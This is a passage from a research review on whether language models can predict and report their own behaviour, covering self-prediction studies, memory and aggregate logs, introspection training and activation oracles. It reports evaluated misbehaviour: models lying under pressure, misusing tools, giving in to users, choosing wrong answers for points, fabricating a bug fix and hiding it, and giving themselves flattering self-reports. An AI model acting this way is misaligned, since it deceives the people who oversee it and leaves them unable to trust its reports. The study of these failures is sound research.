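A word count is simple, but developers care more about conduct, such as whether a model will lie under pressure. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, measured how models behaved and then tested how well their self-reports predicted the results. They used nine evaluations:

- demographic bias in decisions
- giving in when a user disputes a correct answer
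- accuracy on exam questions
- choosing a wrong answer that earns more points
- misusing tools under pressure
- breaking an airline's rules for its booking agent
- handing the airline's customers over to a human
- lying under pressure
- extreme scenarios that invite blackmail, leaks or letting someone die

The twelve entries came from six companies. Six entries were small or medium-sized models. The other six were Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each with and without step-by-step reasoning.

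Each evaluation covers a range of conditions. For giving in, the conditions are exam subjects, such as law, and the rate is the share of a model's correct answers that it abandons after the user disagrees. The simplest self-report question describes the situation and asks the model in how many out of 100 similar situations it would behave that way. Blandfort and Pawar calculated the correlation between predicted and measured rates across the conditions. A model that predicted the same rate for every condition scored zero.

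A low correlation could also come from noisy measurements, so the researchers estimated the highest score that a perfect predictor could reach. They dropped each combination of model and evaluation in which the behaviour was too noisy or too constant to rank the conditions. They chose the wording of the questions using one set of conditions and tested it on another. Before the test, they wrote down 13 predictions, of which nine held, one partly held and three failed.

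In the most important controls, the researchers asked how often "capable AI agents in general" would do the same thing, and tested whether other models' answers about themselves predicted the target model's behaviour. The table gives the average correlations with that behaviour.

| Information supplied | The model's prediction about itself | Its prediction about AI agents in general | Another source |
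|---|---:|---:|---|
| Description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 | Other models' self-reports: 0.10 |
| The model's measured rates in other conditions | 0.19 | not tested | Claude Sonnet 4 with the same record: 0.28 |
| The exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.28 | Other models' predictions about themselves: 0.35 |

Given only a description, models could barely predict where they were more likely to misbehave. Their predictions improved when they saw the exact questions, but the correlation with their behaviour was still only 0.24, which accounts for about 6 per cent of the variation. Asking about AI agents in general worked just as well (0.28, a difference within the margin of error). Predictions made with the exact questions also matched other models' behaviour (0.25) almost as well as the models' own (0.27).

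Models do behave alike in many respects. The average measured behaviour of the other models predicted the target's behaviour at 0.53 without anyone asking the target anything. If $r$ is this correlation for one model on one evaluation and $c$ is the highest that the noise allows, then

$$1-\left(\frac{r}{c}\right)^2$$

estimates how much of the real variation is specific to that model. It was about 4 per cent for exam accuracy, where most models find the same subjects hard, so there was hardly anything for a model to know about itself in particular. For breaking the airline's rules it was about 97 per cent. Unfortunately, that evaluation had only seven test conditions, and the "exact questions" showed only how each long interaction began. So the test was weakest where models had the most to know about themselves.

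After removing what the other models' behaviour could predict, the predictions based on exact questions still correlated weakly with the target's behaviour (0.12), mostly in the evaluations of bias and giving in. Blandfort and Pawar point out that a model could also achieve this by reading the questions well, without any self-knowledge. For direct self-reports, the corresponding correlation was 0.04, which is indistinguishable from zero.

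The models may have had other situations in mind when they reported on themselves. The researchers had another model write new scenarios from the same descriptions and measured how the target behaved in them. That behaviour predicted the original results at only 0.14, so a short description leaves a lot open, and even an accurate self-report could have scored badly. But on two evaluations the self-reports tracked the original results better than behaviour in the new scenarios did, and only the bias evaluation clearly showed the opposite. This explanation also can't account for the weak results with the exact questions.

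### Reading one's own record

Blandfort and Pawar found no sign that a model can make better use of a record of its own behaviour than an outsider can. They gave a model its measured rates in some conditions and asked it to predict the rest. It did worse than Claude Sonnet 4, which had the same record and knew which model it came from.

Claude Sonnet 4 may just be better at reading records. To test this, the researchers had each of the six smaller models read its own record and those of the other five. The models predicted their own behaviour at 0.24 and the others' at 0.25, so they had no advantage in predicting themselves.

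In another check, models had to predict how a named model would do on specific questions. On the exam questions, their predictions about others matched their own performance (0.28) better than the named model's (0.21). The likely reason is that a model starts to answer a question when it reads it, which affects its prediction about any model. So models have some private information, but they don't use it as information about themselves. These data were preliminary, though, and models' related advantage in predicting themselves on the exam questions nearly vanished in the final test.

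### A flattering bias

Models gave more favorable rates when asked about themselves than when asked about AI agents in general. On the six evaluations where a high rate means harm, their rates for themselves were 15 percentage points lower, or 9 points lower with the exact questions. On exam accuracy, where a high rate is good, they gave themselves higher rates. Blandfort and Pawar added this comparison after seeing the test results, so it needs confirmation.

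Part of the gap may come from the form of the question. "Would you give in?" can sound like a request for a policy, to which "I would not" is a natural answer, while "How often would a typical assistant give in?" calls for an estimate. In a check with the smaller models, 72 per cent of individual answers about themselves were exactly zero, compared with 49 per cent of answers to the same question about AI assistants. Spelling out the misconduct made the self-predictions worse. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's average prediction that it would choose a wrong answer for points fell from 75 per cent to zero once the prompt included a plain description of what the test measured.

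More indirect methods did not reveal any hidden knowledge. In one, borrowed from opinion surveys, the model reports only how many of the behaviours on a list it would engage in. Its totals are compared for lists with and without a sensitive item, so it never has to admit to that item directly. The resulting estimates did not correlate with behaviour. Slang and reassurance sometimes led a model to give a number above zero, but what worked for one model did not work for others.

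Tool misuse is the most informative case because every model said it would never do it. GPT-5.5, and Claude Sonnet 5 with reasoning, never misused tools in any test run. The researchers dropped these results because a correlation requires ranking the conditions, which is impossible when the rate is zero in all of them. The correlation scores therefore don't reflect these models' accurate answers. The models that remained in the analysis misused tools in about 42 per cent of runs on average. The low scores don't show that every model's answer was wrong, but because all the models gave the same answer, a user can't use it to determine whether a particular model is safe.

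### Frontier models

To compare frontier and smaller models fairly, Blandfort and Pawar used the four evaluations without long agentic tasks. The frontier models' self-reports scored only 0.02 higher, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.12 to 0.17. When given the exact questions, the frontier models scored 0.36 and the smaller models 0.32. Reasoning improved these predictions for two of the three frontier models, but it also improved their predictions about AI agents in general, so they seem to have got better at working out what an assistant would do with a given question.

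The interval is too wide to rule out a modest improvement. Across all twelve entries, more capable models tended to give better self-reports, with a correlation of 0.48, though chance could easily produce this in so small a group. Parikh's census includes several newer models, such as GPT-6.1 and Claude Sonnet 5.5.

### Training on a record that goes out of date

If a model has no record of its behaviour, developers could train it on one. Blandfort and Pawar did this with four models, using a large set of yes-or-no questions about attitudes and conduct. For each type of question, they measured how much more often a model endorsed a behaviour when that required answering "yes" than when it required answering "no". They chose this gap because it varies a lot between models. They fine-tuned each model on its own measured rates and tested it on types of question they had left out of the training.

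The training raised the correlation between the predicted and actual gap from 0.46 to 0.93 for Llama 3.3 70B and from 0.76 to 0.95 for Gemma 4 31B. But it also changed how the models answered the original questions, much more in Llama than in Gemma, so the record described their old behaviour. Qwen2.5 72B's predictions also fitted its old behaviour (0.95) better than its new behaviour (0.85). A developer could measure again and retrain, but this would change the behaviour again, and the record would become accurate only if these changes eventually became negligible.

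The researchers say that Llama's predictions, too, partly described its old behaviour. Their figures make this doubtful, because the predictions fitted its new behaviour (0.93) better than its old behaviour (0.74). Perhaps training on the record had pulled Llama's behaviour towards its predictions.

The training did not generally carry over to the nine evaluations. Gemma's self-reports about demographic bias improved by 0.41, of which 0.12 probably came from Gemma becoming more like the other models. There was no consistent gain on exam accuracy or giving in. The researchers also repeated the training from *Looking Inward*, in which models learn to predict properties of their reply to a single prompt. Llama's accuracy on that task rose from 45.8 to 73.6 per cent, but its self-reports of rates barely changed, from 0.18 to 0.19.

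Blandfort and Pawar hypothesize that the reply to a single prompt forms during the forward pass, so training only has to connect it to a report. On their account, a rate across situations is a property of the model's overall behaviour that no forward pass represents, so training can only store it as a fact, such as "about 83 per cent for questions of this type". This hypothesis is consistent with the narrow gains.

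The difficulty of averaging over situations can't fully explain the models' weak predictions. They were still weak when the models saw the exact questions and predicted the outcome of each one separately, and the researchers calculated the average. The models may also be bad at estimating the outcomes of their own varied replies to a single question. A probe trained on a model's activations could show whether the model lacks the information or has it and fails to report it, but nobody has yet tried this with these evaluations.

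### Why fine-tuned models do better

Models trained to take risks can say that they take risks, and models trained on random preferences can report how much weight they give to each feature. These results seem to contradict *Strangers to Themselves*, but they involve very different kinds of tendencies from the ones in that paper.

A model trained on gambles has a strong tendency that is consistent across every example. An outsider would notice it almost at once, since a model with no preference would pick the gamble five times in a row only about 3 per cent of the time. A single added vector can produce both the model's choices and its use of the word "risk". By contrast, an ordinary assistant's tendency to give in comes from many kinds of training that have conflicting effects. It may give in 30 per cent of the time in law and 45 per cent in history, and training need not link that difference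 to any words about the model.

The two kinds of study also measure different things. Asking "risk or safety?" tests whether a model knows its general level of risk-taking, while Blandfort and Pawar mainly tested whether a model knows how its behaviour varies between situations. If a model gave in 40 per cent of the time on average and reported that figure for every subject, it would score zero in their study but do well on the kind of test used for risk-taking.

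They argue that models don't know their general level either, because other models' self-reports miss a model's actual rate by almost exactly as much as its own do. On giving in, for instance, the average errors were −0.08 and −0.09. But these are averages over all the models, and each model is one of the "others" for most of the rest, so the two figures would be nearly equal whatever the models reported. The models' uniform claim never to misuse tools is much better evidence, because their actual rates of misuse varied widely.

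An ordinary assistant is trained to describe itself as harmless, and that description may override whatever else its weights contain. But narrow fine-tuning sometimes displaces the description, as it did in the models Vaugrante and colleagues studied.

Models can sometimes report complicated tendencies. Those studied by Plunkett and colleagues could report separate preferences for 100 characters. But each character had a name that the model could use to look up the preferences. Training provides no such label for what a model does when a user disputes its correct answer about law. An experimenter could test whether labels matter by training a model to give in to users at a different rate in each of several subjects, with and without a label for each subject, and then asking it for the rates.

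### Whether there is a lasting self to know

Some philosophers would object that experiments on self-knowledge assume a self. Zakharova, in *Missing the Subject*, argues that introspection takes time and therefore needs a subject that persists through it. She draws on the philosopher Derek Parfit, for whom a person persists through overlapping chains of psychological connections, such as memories, beliefs and desires, with the right kind of cause. Chatbots seem to lack such chains. Each step of a conversation is processed separately, perhaps in a different data centre, and a written record connects the steps. Users still feel that they are dealing with one continuing being, which the philosopher Jonathan Birch calls the persistent interlocutor illusion. Zakharova compares what the model writes about itself to a fictional character's diary, which can read like introspection even though the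 character doesn't exist.

Within a session, the cached activations are a second link, though they could be recomputed from the text alone. Separate sessions normally share neither link. If a lasting subject requires Parfit's connections, a model's sessions don't together form one.

Something does persist, though, namely the weights, and they can make behaviour in unconnected sessions surprisingly coherent. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, gave models 500 cases in each of three fields, such as whether a patient should have a test for kidney disease. They asked about each case with 16 separate prompts, some of which requested a probability and others a decision or a bet. They then supposed that a single number $z$ between 0 and 1, the model's degree of belief, lay behind all its answers to a case. For a yes-or-no decision, the model is

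$$\text{logit}\,\Pr(\text{yes})=\alpha_j+\beta_j\,\text{logit}(z)$$

where logit(*z*) is the logarithm of $z/(1-z)$, and $\alpha_j$ and $\beta_j$ describe how prompt *j* turns belief into action. They estimated *z* from some of the answers and predicted the others. For the most capable models, the predictions put the held-out answers in the right order about 80 to 95 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. Weaker models were much less consistent.

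So a capable model acts in separate sessions as if it had one opinion about the patient, even though it has no memory of the other sessions. The probabilities it states also measure that opinion fairly well, so what it writes in one session helps predict its decisions in others. This result is more encouraging than Blandfort and Pawar's, but the model was stating a belief about a patient, not describing its own habits. Smolin and Wilder also did not test whether another model's statement would have predicted this model's decisions equally well.

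They also ask whether the beliefs belong to the model as a whole, one running instance of it, or a character it adopts. When they let a model reason for a while and then continued from that point several times, they found that its beliefs had changed along the way. A belief formed this way belongs to the session, whereas a tendency to give in to users comes from the weights and whatever instructions set up the assistant's character. That tendency can therefore be known whether or not any subject lasts from one session to the next.

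The lack of continuity explains why a model can't remember how it behaved last week. It doesn't explain why models describe their tendencies badly, because the models with trained preferences had no more continuity and described their tendencies fairly well. Models also gained no advantage from reading their own history. Zakharova would not expect them to, since she thinks a written record is not enough for a persisting subject. But her objection is about whether an accurate report counts as introspection, and experiments on accuracy can't settle that.

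She also concedes that a subject that existed only for a single forward pass might conceivably introspect, so she adds a separate argument. People who feel hungry can't sensibly wonder whether the hunger is someone else's, whereas when a model judges its temperature from a text, it always makes sense to doubt whether the text is its own. The same doubt arises with tendencies, since a model may have good evidence that AI assistants give in to confident users but no particular evidence that it does. But people can make this mistake about their own habits too. Someone who concludes from a recording that they interrupt others might have mistaken another voice for their own, and that wouldn't show that they have no self or no habit of interrupting.

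## How records, training and outside decoders extend what can be known

A model doesn't retain last week's conversations, but software can store them and add them to its context. Developers can also count events across many users' sessions, train a model to report on its own processing, or train a second model to decode the first one's activations. Some of these methods let people learn more about a model without changing what the model can report.

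### Notes from earlier sessions

With a memory feature, the harness puts saved notes or transcripts into the context of later sessions, so a note from March that reads "User is allergic to nuts" can affect a reply in May.

In principle, memory could help a model answer the question of how often it agrees with users who are wrong. Given the transcripts of 200 sessions, it could count the cases. But 200 transcripts may not fit into the context, so the harness has to select or summarise, and this can badly distort a rate. Suppose a model gives in to a false claim in a share $p$ of sessions. If the harness keeps a note on a share $q_1$ of those sessions and a share $q_0$ of the others, the share of notes that describe giving in is

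$$\frac{p\,q_1}{p\,q_1+(1-p)\,q_0}$$

Suppose a model gives in during 10 per cent of its sessions. If the harness keeps notes on half of those sessions, perhaps because those users complained, but on only a twentieth of the rest, the rate calculated from the notes will be 53 per cent.

Memory notes can also understate a model's mistakes. Developers build memory features to help with the user's next request, so a note such as "prefers metric units" is more likely to survive than "I accepted a wrong date". Searching full transcripts avoids relying on a summary, but the results are still a selected sample. A search for arguments about false claims leaves out the ordinary sessions needed to work out a rate.

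A note can also be wrong. If a model ends a session by writing "I corrected the user's dates", that self-report may be a confabulation, and a model that has only the note in a later session can't check it. The note may also describe a model that the company has since replaced.

A model with memory learns about earlier sessions by reading notes, which usually cover a single user. Anyone with the same notes could draw the same conclusions, and Blandfort and Pawar found that models had no advantage over outsiders in interpreting their own records.

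### What developers can learn from many conversations

To find out how a model is generally used, developers have to analyse conversations with many people. Anthropic does this with a system called Clio ("Claude insights and observations"). *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of how to extract private information from such systems, describes how Clio works. One language model reads each chat and writes a short description, such as what the user asked for, leaving out personal details. The system then groups similar descriptions into clusters and removes clusters with only a few chats (fewer than 50, for example) or only a few users. Another model then grades each cluster's summary from 1 to 5 for how well it protects privacy.

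The output is a list of topics and their sizes, which no single session contains. It shows how often each kind of situation comes up, which a model has no way to compute. Suppose that in tests a model gives in to mistaken users 30 per cent of the time about law and 45 per cent about history. If 80 per cent of the relevant conversations are about law and the rest about history, the overall rate is 33 per cent. If the proportions are reversed, it is 42 per cent. The developer couldn't work out which figure applies from the tests alone.

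The privacy rules make such a system less useful for rare behaviour. In a million conversations, something that happens once in 50,000 appears about 20 times, so its cluster would fall below a threshold of 50. The system also counts only what the first model detects. *Clio* (2024), the paper that introduced the system, describes plans to keep moving it to the latest Claude models. A closely related model may well miss the same errors as the model in the conversation.

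Users also face privacy risks. *Clio* acknowledges that personal details may slip through several safeguards at once, and that grouped data could reveal sensitive facts about a community even if it identifies nobody. The model has no access to what the developers find unless someone puts it into the context or trains the model on it.

### Training a model to explain its own computations

Records describe a model's behaviour, but researchers can also train a model to report on its internal processing. They use interpretability tools to find the right answers, then train the model to produce them. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) did this for three kinds of question in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*. They trained a copy of the model to explain the frozen original, then compared the copy with a different model trained on the same explanations.

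In one task, the researchers added a line such as "Hint: B" to a multiple-choice question, and the copy had to say whether the original's answer would change without the hint, and if so, to what. Before training, Qwen3-8B got both parts right only 8.9 per cent of the time and hardly ever said that a hint had mattered. After training, it was right 83.4 per cent of the time, compared with 58.1 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B trained to predict Qwen.

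The copy could succeed by answering the question while ignoring the hint. That would be self-simulation, like the predictions in *Looking Inward*, and would not require the copy to inspect how the hint had affected the original.

Another task involved activation patching, in which researchers replace an activation from one prompt with the corresponding activation from another. For example, they might put an activation from "Rome is the capital of" into a run on "Paris is the capital of" and see whether the answer changes from France to Italy. Qwen predicted the result exactly 64.0 per cent of the time, up from 5.0 per cent before training, and Llama did so 54.1 per cent of the time.

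In the third task, the explainer received a direction from the residual stream of Llama 3.1 8B and had to describe the text that activates it, such as "city names". Another model rated how well the descriptions matched reference descriptions, with scores given here out of 100. Llama 3.1 8B scored 76.2 on its own directions, and Qwen3-8B scored 70.3 on the same task. The much larger Llama 3.1 70B scored at most 74.1, even after preliminary training to align its activations with the smaller model's.

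Li and colleagues conclude that models have privileged access to their own internals. But Llama 3 8B, a closely related model, scored 77.0, which is statistically indistinguishable from the target model's score when explaining itself. The two were again equal on ordinary activations, which the explainers had not seen in training, while Qwen scored less than half as much. The researchers point out that having similar activations is what helps, and a closely related model has those too.

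In the patching and description tasks, an experimenter also gives the explainer the relevant vector as an input, so the explainer is interpreting that vector rather than monitoring its own current state. If a company released the trained copy, the released model would explain its predecessor. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't self-explanation in the strictest sense.

### Training a model to notice an injection

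Concept injection avoids this problem because the model has to report a change to its own activations while it answers. In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) fine-tuned seven open models on 500 concepts and tested them on 121 others. After training, Qwen 2.5 32B detected 95.5 per cent of injections, up from 7.9 per cent, and named the right concept 71.2 per cent of the time, with no false alarms. The weakest model, Llama 3 8B, reached 43.3 per cent.

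There is a simple reason to expect training to work. If $v$ is the injected vector, $\alpha$ its strength and $\Sigma$ the covariance of the activations across ordinary prompts, the best possible detector under standard assumptions has a signal-to-noise ratio of

$$\text{SNR}=\alpha\sqrt{v^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}v}$$

An injection is easy to detect if it is large compared with the normal variation in that direction. A weighted sum of the activations is enough to compute the signal, so fine-tuning only has to build that sum and connect it to the words "I detect an injection". Consistent with the formula, detection in Gemma 2 9B rose with injection strength, from almost nothing below a strength of 1 to more than 90 per cent at 2.

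The training taught Gemma to detect only some kinds of tampering. Fonseca Rivera and Africa also made vectors in other ways and scaled them to the same length. Gemma detected between 64 and 96 per cent of those that pointed in roughly the same direction as the training vectors, but at most 9 per cent of those that didn't. It also reported nothing for 94 per cent of random vectors. The researchers count this as a success because a random vector carries no concept and the training included such vectors as a control, but adding a random vector is still tampering.

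Detecting an injection did not help the models resist it. The researchers injected vectors that pushed five models towards a particular wrong answer to a factual question. After the training, all five gave that answer more often than before, and Gemma's rate rose from 14.1 to 39.6 per cent. This was partly because strong injections made the untrained models incoherent, whereas the trained models stayed fluent and gave the wrong answer. The training also lowered Gemma's score on a set of school mathematics problems from 82.8 to 13.0 per cent, though slightly weakening the adapter recovered some of the loss without reducing detection.

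### Reporting which experts were active

Real users rarely inject vectors, so a model's reports on states that occur in normal operation would be more useful. Geiping (2026), in *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models*, trained models to give such reports. Proprioception is the sense by which people know the position of their limbs without looking. Geiping distinguishes it from introspection because an observer can check a person's report of where their arm is against its actual position.

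His main example comes from mixture-of-experts models. Many layers in these models contain a set of smaller networks called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. A user might ask, "Which expert did layer 17 rank highest for the token 'cat'?" The answer isn't in the text, but anyone who can see the computation can look it up.

Training a model on stored records can make those records out of date, so Geiping didn't store any. At each training step, he read the correct answer from the same forward pass used to train the model, so it always described the current weights. When training had changed the correct answer, the models mostly gave the new one.

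The table shows the percentage of correct answers for LFM2.5-8B-A1B, a small model with 32 experts per layer. The important comparison is with a lookup table that gives the most common answer for the same token and question, because a model could learn such a lookup table without access to its present state.

| Question about a given token | Lookup table | Trained model |
|---|---:|---:|
| Which expert ranked first? | 19.0 | 62.8 |
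| What was the likeliest next token, other than the one that followed? | 14.1 | 67.9 |
| How uncertain was the next-token prediction (its entropy)? | 21.8 | 53.8 |
| What share of the routing weight went to the top expert? | 5.6 | 8.4 |
| At which layer did the prediction settle? | 40.2 | 42.1 |
| What probability did an intermediate layer give to the next token? | 76.5 | 78.1 |

The model clearly learned to answer the first three questions. A version that Geiping trained only on the first question got 70.5 per cent right, and 62.5 per cent even where the lookup table was wrong. The model learned almost nothing about the last three questions, although a score of 78.1 per cent would look impressive without the comparison.

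A model might still recompute the routing from the text instead of detecting what happened. To separate these possibilities, Geiping used the small rounding differences that arise naturally when a computer processes a request together with others rather than alone. When two experts are nearly tied, these differences can change which one ranks first, even though the text and weights stay the same. In these cases the model named one of the two but could only guess which had ranked first. This failure is consistent with either recomputing the routing or detecting it imprecisely. Geiping also forced the router to make different choices. The model's reports stayed above chance for some of these changes, but not when he replaced the top expert with a random one.

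### Does training reveal access or build a skill?

One view is that fine-tuning only teaches a model the format of the answer and so reveals access it already had. One piece of evidence is that Llama reached between 71 and 89 per cent of its final scores in describing its own features with only 0.8 per cent of the training data. Fonseca Rivera and Africa also found that, both before and after training, a single fixed transformation predicts quite well how an injected vector changes as it passes through Gemma's later layers. They suggest that fine-tuning redirects an existing computation towards the report.

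That computation may not have been a detector. Any network that carries information forward will transform a vector in some regular way, and the resulting direction in the untrained Gemma did not trigger a report in the trained one. Singh and colleagues left fine-tuned models out of their tests because training may give a model a mechanism for the task rather than reveal a general capacity.

If training revealed a general capacity, learning one kind of self-report should improve others. Ethan Perez and Robert Long proposed that training on questions with checkable answers might make models more reliable on questions that nobody can check, but Geiping's results offer little support for this. After training on all twelve of his question types, LFM2.5 was no better at predicting its own behaviour. It reported 11.5 per cent of injected concepts, up from zero, but also raised false alarms 8 per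 cent of the time. A version trained only on questions about next-token predictions had more false alarms (34.9 per cent) than detections (20.6 per cent).

The evidence therefore suggests that training builds narrow skills from information already in the network. Training doesn't always have to target the report. In Atkinson and colleagues' experiments, training on choices alone was sometimes enough, and a Gemma 4 model that reported its preferences accurately also stored them in earlier layers. The effects of Plunkett and colleagues' second round of training also generalised to new characters, but the task was the same. A trained skill is good enough for someone who needs a particular report, as long as they test it on the cases where they intend to use it.

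### Changing the behaviour to fit the report

Li and colleagues mention that one could also reverse this kind of training to make a model's behaviour match its explanations. *Counterfactual reflection training*, a method from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, does something similar. The researchers took transcripts of Claude Haiku 4.5 working on 10,000 tasks, cut each off at a random point, and added a question such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?" The model wrote a reflection while its context contained twenty principles from Anthropic's constitution (its statement of how Claude should behave). The researchers then trained the model to produce the same reflection without the principles in its context. They did not train it on any of the actions in the transcripts.

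Nobody asked the model to reflect during the tests. In one test, the model was put in the position of an agent that had failed to find a software bug and had fabricated one by editing the code. It then had to summarize its progress. The average score fell from 0.25 to 0.07, on a scale where 0 meant admitting the fabrication and 1 meant presenting it as real. In another test, instructions gave the model a professional role with a hidden aim, such as exaggerating legal risks to win larger fees. The deception score fell from 0.38 to 0.05.

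After the training, words such as "honestly" and "ethical" were more active in the J-space before the model replied. When the researchers deleted the representations of 176 such words on the fabrication test, the trained model's score rose from 0.07 to 0.22, while the original model's stayed at 0.25, so the improvement on that test depended largely on those representations. The evidence from the deception test is less clear, because deleting 63 words raised the trained model's score by 0.18 but also raised the original model's by 0.10. More than half of that effect may therefore have nothing to do with the training.

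This method shows that what a model is ready to say can affect what it does, but it doesn't make the model better at observing itself. The reflections were based on a list of principles, not on measurements of what the model was representing. A model trained to write such reflections may write equally thoughtful ones when its behaviour has not improved, so they become weaker evidence of how it behaves, even if the training does improve its behaviour.

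### Decoders that turn activations into text

People can also bypass the model's own report. An *activation oracle* is a language model trained to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in ordinary language. The Jacobian lens gives a list of single words, whereas an oracle can write a sentence. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, built theirs by fine-tuning a copy of the model under study. They record activations $v_i$ from the original, then add them to the oracle's own activations $h_i$ at a row of placeholder tokens:

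$$h'_i=h_i+\lVert h_i\rVert\,\frac{v_i}{\lVert v_i\rVert}$$

A question follows, such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" The formula rescales each recorded activation to the length of the activation it is added to, so the oracle receives its direction but not its original size. The oracle was trained on about a million examples, including questions about hidden instructions and tasks that involved guessing the text before or after an activation.

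Models trained to conceal information provide a good test of the oracle. In one set of models, each had learned to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it. The oracle identified the word from the activations 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier interpretability method. In two of three such tests, it also matched or beat the best methods that use only text, one of which is to start a user's message with "The secret is" and let the model finish it.

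An oracle can also recover much less information than the model's own answers provide. Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned models on facts about 100 invented people, then gave the oracle the activations from a prompt containing only a name. The oracle correctly answered about 14 per cent of questions such as "What is this person's favorite food?" for open models and about 35 per cent for Claude Haiku 3.5. The fine-tuned models answered more than 80 per cent of open-ended questions correctly. An oracle is therefore most useful when a model won't or can't report something.

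An activation oracle's errors are hard to spot because it has not learned to express uncertainty and will answer even when it has little information. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) add that its answers can be too vague to be wrong. It may also reconstruct the surrounding text from the activations and answer from that, in which case a person could have done as well by reading the transcript. To discourage this reconstruction, they trained on questions about the later part of a model's reasoning, using activations from the earlier part, and chose questions that were hard to answer from the earlier text alone.

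They also found that they could filter out errors by asking the oracle ten times and keeping an answer only if at least eight replies agreed. On the secret-word test, this raised accuracy from 46.6 to 94.3 per cent but kept only 19.4 per cent of the cases. Out of 1,000 cases, the filter would keep about 183 correct answers and discard roughly 280 other correct ones. The filter suits someone who needs to rely on a particular claim, but not someone looking for everything a model might be hiding.

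Some apparent failures come from how researchers score the oracle. When they asked it whether a model was flattering its user, it was right half the time, no better than guessing, because it nearly always answered "No". But its relative preference for "Yes" was higher when the model was flattering, giving an AUROC of 0.83. The oracle had information that its plain answers didn't show, much as Gemma's default "No" masks some of the injections it could report.

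The oracle's answer is not the model's self-report, even when the oracle began as a copy of the model, because the original doesn't produce the answer and normally never receives it. A correct answer shows that the activations contain some information, but not that the original uses it or could put it into words. A wrong answer may be the oracle's own confabulation. If an engineer pasted the oracle's answer into the original model's context, the model would be reading a record.
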